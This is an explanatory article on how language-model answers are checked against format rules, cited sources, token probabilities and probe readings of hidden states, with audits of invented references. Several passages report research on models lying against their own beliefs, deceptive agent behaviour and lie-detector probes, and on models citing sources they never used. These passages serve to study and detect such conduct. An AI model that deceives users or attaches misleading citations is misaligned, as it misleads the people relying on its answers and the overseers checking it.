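# Checking a language model's answers against its cited evidence, token probabilities and internal states

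## What is compared when an answer is checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and research tools use these models to answer factual questions, and many attach citations to their sentences. The text reads equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, so users need a way to check it. The simplest is to look the fact up. When there is no time for that, or no reference answer exists, researchers compare the answer with the format the user asked for, the source it cites, the probabilities from which the model drew its words, or the internal activations that produced those probabilities.

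Each of these comparisons tests whether two things are consistent. An answer is correct only if it matches the facts, so it can agree with its cited source, the model's token probabilities and the model's activations and still be false.

In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, in one sentence with a citation. A search component supplies three passages, and the model writes, "The capital of Australia is Canberra [2]." Passage 2 is the sentence "Canberra, the federal capital of Australia, has housed the national parliament since 1927." For the city's name, the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.83, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.02. A small classifier that takes the model's activations as input scores the finished sentence 0.91 for truth.

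### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for these models, the lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block processes the result, and both add their output to that position's list (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The list at one layer and one token position is called a *hidden state*. A model called Gaperon, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). Only the last position can draw on the whole text so far, and its final hidden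 state determines the next token.

To get from that hidden state to a word, the model multiplies it by a matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, a *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the last hidden state, LN is a rescaling and W is the matrix. Suppose the vocabulary held only three cities, with logits of 6.0 for Canberra, 4.3 for Sydney and 2.3 for Melbourne. The exponentials of these logits are about 403, 74 and 10, and dividing each by their sum gives *token probabilities* of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences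 between logits. The difference between the logits of two competing answers is the *margin*, which is 1.7 for Canberra over Sydney.

A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model would write "Sydney" in about 15 runs out of 100. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

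The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. If "Canberra" has probability 0.83 and the full stop after it 0.90, their joint probability is 0.75. Long answers therefore tend to have low probabilities, and researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.86. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, warn against inferring too much from a single written answer. A decoder that takes the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one a higher total probability. A correct answer's probability is also divided among its different wordings ("Canberra", "the city of Canberra").

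### Four comparisons and the access each needs

Checking the *required form* needs only the text. A short program can confirm that the answer is one sentence and that the marker [2] points to a passage the search component supplied. A false answer such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney [2]" would also pass.

Checking an answer against the cited passage also needs only text, but a person or program must judge whether the passage supports the answer. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a *verifier* as a function that takes a claim and a passage and returns 1 if the passage supports the claim and 0 if not, sometimes with a score in between. A *gold label* is a human's verdict on the same pair, against which the verifier's verdict can be tested. Text alone does not show whether the model used the cited passage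 to write the answer. To find that out, an investigator must at least change the passages and run the model again.

Comparing an answer with *token probabilities* requires the logarithms of those probabilities, called log-probabilities, which a provider may not return with the text. The investigator can look up how probable "Canberra" was when the model wrote it, or ask the model whether the finished claim is true, yes or no, and take the probability that the first token of the reply is "yes".

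Only someone who can run a model from its weights can read its *hidden states*. That means its developer, or anyone if the developer has published the weights. Researchers usually read hidden states with a *probe*. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a probe that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 2.3 becomes 0.91, the score in the example. Researchers fit the probe's weights on statements they have already labelled, so the score depends on which statements they chose and is not a measured probability that the sentence is true.

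*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives the clearest example of how much access to token probabilities and internal states can add. The researchers asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises; half did. The model answered YES every time, so its text carried no information about validity. But the margin between YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, and a probe on the hidden states ranked them better.

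### Six properties that come apart

An answer is *correct* if it is true, and a passage *supports* it if a careful reader would accept it based on that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a passage can support a false answer, because sources can be mistaken. Goo and colleagues tested the difference by applying a support verifier to medical questions whose labels record whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. The verifier's agreement with the labels was close to chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is expected because the verifier does not measure correctness.

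A *faithful citation* points to a source that the model actually used. Wallat and colleagues also require the source to support the statement, but the requirement that the model used the source is the new part of their definition and the harder one to test. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a test in which a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

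*Calibration* is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.83, about 83% of them are correct. *Coherence* concerns whether the probabilities given to logically related questions are consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) describe a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that the same claim lacks support, though the two should sum to one. They tested an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The sum of its first-token probabilities for each pair differed from one by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both statements.

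Checking coherence doesn't require labels, as measuring calibration does, but coherence never proves that a model is well calibrated. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives two short counterexamples to show that neither property implies the other. In the first, half the claims in a set are true, and a model assigns probability 1 to every true claim, 0 to every false claim and 0.5 to every negation. The probabilities are calibrated for both the claims and the negations, but those of a claim and its negation never sum to 1. In the second, a model assigns 0.9 to every claim and 0.1 to every negation, which is perfectly coherent but badly calibrated, because half the claims are false. Some kinds of incoherence do prove miscalibration, however.

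A check for *honesty* compares a statement with what the model "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently, across related questions, when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. A lie is a statement that departs from the belief and aims to make someone accept it, while an inaccuracy is a false belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Even a perfect lie detector would not test truth, because a deluded system could say many false things that it believes without setting the detector off, as *Truthful AI* (2021) noted. The notion of belief is itself in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt meant to induce a lie may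 simply change what the model believes, and that for present models the facts may not determine which has happened.

Small changes to the Canberra example pull the six properties apart.

| Variation on the example | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra [2]", but passage 2 only describes the city's climate | Correctness | Support |
| "Canberra [2]", and passage 2 supports it, but the model answered without using it and added the marker afterwards | Correctness, support | Faithful citation |
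| "Sydney [3]", copied from a travel page that contains the mistake | Support, faithful citation | Correctness |
| "Sydney" at 0.95, "not Sydney" at 0.05, a probe score of 0.93, and the same answer whenever anyone asks neutrally | Coherence, honesty | Correctness |
| "Sydney" at 0.60, in a set of answers at 0.60 of which 60% are true | Calibration | Correctness |
| "Canberra", written to mislead by a model whose settled answer is Sydney | Correctness | Honesty |
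| 0.7 for "Canberra is the capital" and 0.6 for "Canberra is not the capital" | Correctness of the preferred answer, perhaps calibration | Coherence |

### Measuring how well a check works

Suppose a probe scores four true statements at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four false ones at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement has the higher score in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs of a true and a false statement. This fraction, about 0.81, is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers write as AUC). Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

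Turning a ranking into verdicts requires a threshold. If statements above 0.55 pass, three of the four true ones pass and three of the four false ones fail. *Sensitivity* (also called recall), the share of good cases that the check labels correctly, is then 0.75, and so is *specificity*, the same share for bad cases. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers sensitivity to 0.5 and raises specificity to 1. Lowering it to 0.05 lets everything pass, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0. The AUROC is 0.81 in all three cases. Villuri and colleagues found that their small model also passed everything. Its margins had an AUROC of 0.887, but all of them were on the YES side of the threshold.

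A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Work on detection commonly treats the bad cases as "positives", as this benchmark does, so readers need to check which class a paper's sensitivity refers to.

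### Where to make the check

One approach is to check the answer's text against its cited evidence. Readers can repeat this check, and human labels give "supported" a testable meaning; Goo and colleagues build their method on this. Wallat and colleagues argue that support is not enough where the documents are complex and the stakes high, as in law or medicine, because a model may answer from memory and then attach any source that fits. Khan and Bhuyan put the rate of such citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. These citations still serve a reader who only wants to confirm a fact, but a reader who wants to know where the answer came from needs the source the model used.

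Other researchers propose checking answers against the model's output probabilities or hidden states instead of text. Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to about 1,700 factual questions and found that a probe on hidden states ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than any score they built from token probabilities, by 40% on average across three models. Villuri and colleagues argue that most of this "hidden knowledge" is already in the logits. In their experiments, the probe outperformed the logit margin by 0.076 AUROC for the smallest model and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. The first study tested factual recall and the second tested judgments of logical conclusions, so neither result refutes the other. The question matters in practice because it determines whether an auditor needs the model's weights or only its log-probabilities.

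The case for checking internal states also depends on what a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, which suggests that they had learned to track obedience as well as truth, or instead of it. A new probe, trained on data that separates the two, scored 1.0 on the same test. This can be seen as a fix, though the team expects that more such confusions remain to be found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) adds that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions can distinguish between those instructions even when the response contains no claim that could be a lie.

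Wherever the check takes place, it produces a number whose meaning is also disputed. Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers over the same cited answers and got rates of unsupported citations from about 3% to about 18%. The most lenient verifier had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54 on human-labelled claims, and the strictest had 0.25 and 0.97, although their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.88 and 0.90). Much of the higher rate therefore comes from a strict verifier rejecting good citations. Goo and colleagues conclude that rates from different papers are comparable only if both papers name the same verifier and protocol. It remains unclear how closely correcting for a verifier's known errors can recover the true rate, and how many human labels that would take.

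## Checks on form: references, quotations and output format

Some questions about an answer can be settled exactly, such as whether a quoted sentence occurs in passage 2 or whether a citation marker points to a supplied passage. One position is that ordinary software should settle all such questions before any model judges the rest. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on every run, and an engineer can trace a wrong verdict to a particular line of code. A second language model may misread the source or share the first model's mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If software removes broken references and misquotations first, the human or machine judge only has to decide whether each cited passage supports its claim.

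Rules that check form cover very little of what makes an answer good. They also have errors of their own, which are easy to mistake for errors by the model. In several recent studies, faulty rules produced most of the apparent failures.

### One answer through six checks

Suppose the user in the Canberra example wants a reply that a program can read. The reply must be in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, and must follow a *schema*, which declares the fields and the type of value each one holds. The permitted answers are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. The model writes:

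```
{"answer": "Canberra", "passage": 2,
 "quote": "Canberra, the federal capital of Australia,  has housed the national parliament since 1927",
 "source": {"title": "A Short History of Canberra", "author": "Ellery", "year": 1998}}
```

The book, like the rest of the example, is invented. Assume that a library catalogue lists it.

| Check | Rule | Result | Near miss that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
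| Parsing | A JSON parser reads the whole reply without error | Pass | "Here is your answer:" before the first bracket |
| Schema | Every required field is there, with the right type | Pass | "2" as text instead of the number 2 |
| Permitted option | The answer is one of the three cities | Pass | "Canberra, ACT" |
| Marker | The search component supplied a passage with this number | Pass (it supplied three) | 4 |
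| Quotation | The quote occurs in passage 2, ignoring extra spaces and closing punctuation | Pass, despite a double space and a missing full stop | "since 1928" |
| Reference | A catalogue lists this title with this author and year | Pass | The right title with another author |

The first three near misses contain the right answer, so failing a check on form doesn't make an answer false. The order matters because a program can't look for a quotation in a reply it can't parse. The sixth check needs a third outcome besides pass and fail, because the book may exist even if the catalogue doesn't respond.

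### Constrained decoding

Instead of testing a finished reply, a program can prevent the model from writing an invalid one. At each step of *constrained decoding*, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the new probability of an allowed token as

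P′(token) = P(token) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens at that step. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.50, Sydney 0.09 and Melbourne 0.01 at the point where the city belongs, and spreads the other 0.40 over openings such as "The". Z is then 0.60, and the three cities end up with 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02.

Rules of this kind can guarantee that a reply passes the first five checks, provided the model finishes it. The citeformer documentation page *Verification* describes a software library that prevents a model from writing a citation number outside the supplied list. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to quotations. While the model writes a quotation, the program allows only tokens that match the cited document's text.

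Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the number of outputs that fitted the schema from between 11 and 14 per model to all 14. They also made two models give receipt prices as correct numbers instead of text. Another task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, and constraints didn't fix this because the schema also accepted a single action. A model with 1 billion parameters produced both actions and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

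### Whether forcing a format changes accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't reduce expected accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed, the constraint permits the correct answer, and a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Constraining divides the probability of each permitted answer by the product of the Z values along its path. None of these values exceeds 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof doesn't cover any accuracy lost by asking for a format or by making the model reason inside one. On reasoning inside a format, they cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a restrictive output format with no room for reasoning limits what a model can express.

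Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without constraints. They tested ten models and four formats on mathematics, science, logic and writing. In the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcing it. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it from the request alone. Letting the model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when only asked for a format.

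Nguyen and colleagues found similar results in experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers. For example, in a puzzle where the answer was the last letters of four names, the program allowed only four-letter answers. Such gains depend on knowing something about the answer in advance, which is rarely possible for an open factual question.

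Verma (2026) instead attributes the loss in accuracy to enforcement, in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Lee and colleagues found one model that fits this view, GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 2.7 points in mathematics when only asked for XML but 59.4 when the decoder enforced it. Enforcement usually does little harm, but it can fail badly with a particular model and format, so anyone relying on it should test that combination.

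Strictly enforcing an output format also makes errors harder to see. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that strict enforcement in small models turned some visible format errors into wrong answers that matched the schema. Retrying can fix broken JSON, but a format check doesn't detect a wrong value in the right field. Across 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly every output parsed, but the share of correct values was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than the share of outputs that parsed.

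### When the parser fails and the model gets the blame

Many tests let models answer in free text, so a program has to find the answer in the reply before scoring it. Verma ran Qwen3-8B once on 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored the same saved replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%, because some replies put their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "the answer is", gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

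Length limits cause a similar problem, since a reply that stops early may contain no answer to extract. The same model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Differences in number formats between languages can also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely available parser that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read the German "1.000" (one thousand) as 1.

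These errors can distort comparisons because their frequency varies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule-based parser failed on 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's replies to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies to GPQA, a harder set.

Researchers also disagree about how to count a reply that can't be parsed. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records these failures separately but counts them as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, after a hand check of 500 replies in which the parser succeeded on 98.7%. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and the other 10 replies can't be parsed, its accuracy is 80% by the first method and 89% by the second. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports both how often the mathematics is right and how often the answer is also readable by the next program.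 Reporting both figures is the clearest solution, since they measure different things.

Extraction is also where the case for using rules first is weakest. Lee and colleagues tried to score mathematics answers with software that recognises equivalent formulas, but it kept missing correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, which made formatting seem to hurt performance more than it did. They switched to a language model as judge. A rule may be able to determine exactly whether two formulas are equal, but it has to find them first. Verma advises testing any extraction rule on hand-labelled replies before trusting its scores.

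### Matching quotations

How strict a quotation check is depends on which differences the program ignores. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a strict check. A model quotes the place where its own solution first goes wrong, and the program searches the solution for those words, ignoring only spacing and different encodings of the same character. If the program doesn't find them, the attempt counts as a failure.

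Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models often change a few words when they quote. Their repair method searches the cited document for the most similar passage and accepts it if the two share at least 70% of their distinct words. This standard is loose, because adding "not" to a sentence of ten different words still leaves an overlap of 10/11, or 91%. The system then prints the document's own wording, which corrects the quotation but not any claim the model based on the misquotation.

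*Evidotes* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) checked quotations from a working browser extension that adds claims from medical papers and patients' posts to Reddit discussions. The extension had produced 293 claims with 624 pairs of quotations and sources, of which 621 could still be checked. After normalising the text, the researchers found 480 quotations (77.3%) word for word in the source. They accepted another 121 (19.5%) because BERTScore, a program that compares meanings, gave them a similarity score of at least 0.85. Together these make 601 of 621, or 96.8% (the paper gives 96.7%). The 77.3% figure is the relevant one for text inside quotation marks, because the higher figure measures whether the source contains something similar.

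The paper reports that all quotations checked out for 275 of 293 claims (89%) and some of them for 15 (11%), but those counts work out to 93.9% and 5.1%. The counts are more credible, because they add up to 293 with the 3 claims that had no matching quotation, while the printed percentages already add up to 100% without those 3. A doctor also reviewed the 20 quotations that had failed both tests and judged that 11 of the claims followed from their sources after all, so more than half of the alarms were false.

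### Finding out whether a reference exists

No catalogue lists every publication, so a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. This problem arose when Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The team looked for titles that don't exist and left out the 18.2% of references without a title.

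Their program searched for each title in two large open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted a record if the titles differed by at most three character edits, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This matched 95.1% of references. A small language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched. Re-extracting badly parsed titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar, where a work without its own record still counted as real if it had at least three citations or mentions. With a lower threshold, an invented reference might have passed because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that cited it.

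Obscure journals and formatting errors had produced unmatched references at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT appeared, so Zhao and colleagues took November 2022 as their baseline and counted only the excess over it as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. From these rates they estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025, using a fitted growth curve for the last months of the year. They call the figure conservative because their matching rules were lenient. As a test, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four, the share they found to be invented agreed with the estimate within sampling error.

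This method measures how common invented references are but does not identify them. Accusing a particular paper requires checking each reference, and most alarms are false. In an audit of computing-education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that such a check can be badly wrong. The paper's first version reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and it had extracted no citations at all from 16 papers. İlter then read the reference lists from the papers' source files, separated "not found" from "not checked", and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. He found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). None of the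 939 citations flagged in the first version was among those 13.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. Two of these carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier would have confirmed them. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts a substantial mismatch in the author list as a failure, but in İlter's audit an automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine, mostly because the altered titles no longer led to the real paper.

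Asking a model for more citations may not help. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 documents with four systems and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Unsupported claims were more common without those requirements. The sample is small, but it suggests that demanding references can reduce unsupported claims while increasing invalid references.

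### Real sources that don't support the claim

Suppose the model had answered "Sydney", cited passage 3 and quoted it correctly: "Sydney is the largest city in Australia." If the reference were genuine, this reply would pass all six checks. The quoted sentence is true, but it doesn't support the answer.

The doctor who reviewed the Evidotes output found the same problem in practice. In a random sample of 50 claims whose quotations had passed, the quoted source directly supported 43. Five others combined information from several sources, and two were only weakly connected to their source. One of those two, a general claim about the long-term management of an underactive thyroid, cited a Reddit discussion of a new cell implant.

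Yeginbergen and colleagues tested whether models quote the right part of a document, using F1 scores, which penalise wrong citations as well as missing ones. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 43 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 17 for quoting the right passages, even though constrained decoding forced every quotation to be word for word. For this reason, citeformer runs a separate model to judge whether each source implies the sentence that cites it, although its grammar already rules out citations to sources that were never supplied. Zhao and colleagues think that real references attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented references and harder to detect.

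## Checks against the cited evidence

A reader doesn't need to know anything about the model to see that the quotation about Sydney's size doesn't support the answer "Sydney". On one view, people should judge every answer by whether its sources support it, whatever happened inside the model. Any reader can repeat the check, even on a commercial system whose weights are private. When an answer fails the check, an editor can weaken the claim or find a better source, whereas a low token probability doesn't show what to change.

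### The definition and the first automatic benchmark

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement meets the standard if a typical reader would agree that it is true according to the source, whether or not it is actually true. Annotators first check that they can interpret the statement in its context, because they can't compare "It moved there in 1927" with a source without knowing what "it" and "there" mean.

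Human judgments of this kind are expensive and hard to reproduce. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated them in a benchmark called ALCE, which takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. A system has to search a large collection of 100-word passages, write an answer and cite passages for each sentence.

An early result showed that answers can be similarly correct but differ widely in how well their citations support them. On ambiguous factual questions, a 2023 version of ChatGPT that read five passages before answering gave 40.4% of the expected short answers, and its citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When the model answered from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers, but the citations supported only 26.7% of the sentences.

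### Computing citation recall and precision

A checker splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the passages it cites, judges whether those passages support it, and then combines the judgments into scores.

Suppose the user in the Canberra example asks for more detail, and the model writes three sentences with four citations. Passage 2 reads "Canberra, the federal capital of Australia, has housed the national parliament since 1927", and passage 3 reads "Sydney is the largest city in Australia."

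| Sentence | Do its passages support it together? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia [2][3]. | Yes | [2] only |
| Canberra has housed the national parliament since 1927, but Sydney is a larger city [2][3]. | Yes | [2] and [3] |
| The government chose the site in 1908 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | No, it cites nothing | None |

*Citation recall* is the share of claims whose cited passages, read together, fully support them. Here it is 2/3, or 0.67. The third sentence is true, but it counts as a failure because it gives no evidence.

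*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to a supported claim. A citation fails if its passage doesn't support the claim alone and the other passages cited for the claim support it just as well without it. In the first sentence, passage 3 meets both conditions, so its citation fails. In the second, the two passages support the claim only together, so both citations count. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 0.75.

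*Wyvern* (2026), a recent system for generating reports, still uses these formulas. Write f(R, c) = 1 if the passages R together support the claim c, and 0 if they don't. For N claims, where claim cᵢ cites the passages Rᵢ:

recall = Σᵢ f(Rᵢ, cᵢ) / N

A citation counts towards precision if all the sources cited for a claim are together judged to support it, and either that citation is judged to support the claim on its own or the remaining citations are judged not to support it.

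The scores depend on how the checker splits the answer, even if every judgment about what the passages support stays the same. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim. Suppose a checker instead splits the second sentence at "but" and the third into a claim about the date and a claim about the compromise. Recall becomes 3/5, or 0.60. If the checker assigns both of the second sentence's citations to each half, there are six claim-citation pairs. Only three count, so precision falls to 0.50.

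Pairing claims with citations more accurately can undo part of this. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes ALiiCE, a method that splits a sentence into claims by its grammar and considers the position of each citation. If the model had put [2] after "1927" and [3] at the end, and the checker had matched each claim only to its own marker, precision would have returned to 0.75.

Citations at the end of a paragraph cause a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, because models often use one source for several related sentences. ALCE would count those earlier sentences as uncited.

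### Entailment classifiers and prompted models

ALCE uses an *entailment classifier* for the third step, judging support. This kind of model is trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the second follows from the first. In ALCE, the first text is the joined passages and the second is the claim. ALCE's classifier, TRUE, has 11 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels and measured an accuracy of 85.1% for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

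The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model with the claim, the passages and instructions that specify what counts as support. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the prompt instructs the model to respect a claim's dates, scale and conditions, and not to supply missing premises. A classifier instead applies whatever standard it learned from its training pairs.

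*CiteVerifier* (Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki, 2025) compared both kinds of judge on 100 correct answers and 100 altered versions of them. In some tests the researchers also removed or replaced a document that the answer needed. GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 87.7% and TRUE 85.7%. Llama 3 8B accepted 97% of the supported sentences but rejected only 55% of the unsupported ones, so it would make poorly sourced answers look better supported than they are. TRUE's accuracy fell to 75.8% on a Polish translation, where it rejected many good citations. The English comparison may overstate TRUE's accuracy, because the researchers had used it to filter the correct answers before checking them by hand.

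Prompted models may also be biased when they judge text from their own family. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged answers from the New Bing search engine with about 85% accuracy, but warns that this result may be biased because GPT-4 had also written those answers.

### Two labels or several

Labelling each claim as supported or unsupported makes results easy to average, but the average doesn't show how partly supported claims were counted. Two reviewers for *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that writes reports on start-ups for investors, rated 240 cited claims. Sources fully supported 84.2% of them and at least partly supported 93.3%, so counting partly supported claims as supported raises the figure by about nine points. The reviewers also made more corrections to qualify overstated or partly supported claims (12) than to remove or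 replace unsupported ones (8).

More labels can also separate problems that need different fixes. The judge in *CompareDR* chooses among supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited, so a page that fails to load doesn't count as contradicting the claim. The judge also gives a separate verdict on whether the claim is true. It may use other evidence for that verdict, but that evidence can't make a citation count as supporting the claim when it doesn't.

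Judges are less reliable at choosing the exact label than at spotting a problem. For *GANDR* (2026), a legal question-answering system, two annotators with legal training sorted 148 claims into supported, partial, unsupported and miscited, and agreed on 88.5% of them. Among the claims they agreed on, the system's automated judge flagged 87.5% of those the annotators had questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. The paper recommends relying on the flag and treating the specific label as advisory. Yeginbergen and colleagues scored support from 1 to 5 and found that people and models disagreed most often about neighbouring scores, usually 1 and 2. Their final analysis groups the scores into no, partial and full support, which removes that disagreement.

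### Why the judgment is hard

*AttributionBench* (2024) combined existing collections of human-labelled claims and sources to test automatic judges. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to label claims as supported or unsupported reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%. Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common one. Most of the more than 300 errors analysed came from the judge overlooking fine detail or from a mismatch between what the judge and the human annotators could see. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but these causes are not specific to it.

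The Canberra passage shows how small the deciding detail can be. The claim "Canberra became the capital of Australia in 1927" shares almost every important word with passage 2, but the passage gives 1927 as the year parliament moved in, and a city can be a capital before its parliament arrives. A careful reader would reject the citation, while a judge that relies on overlapping words would accept it. The second kind of error arises when an annotator reads a whole web page and the judge receives only an excerpt, so both may be right about the text they were given.

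### What audits have found

Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to audit medical answers. A language model splits each response into statements and judges whether the cited pages support them. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. The response-level figure is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a whole answer.

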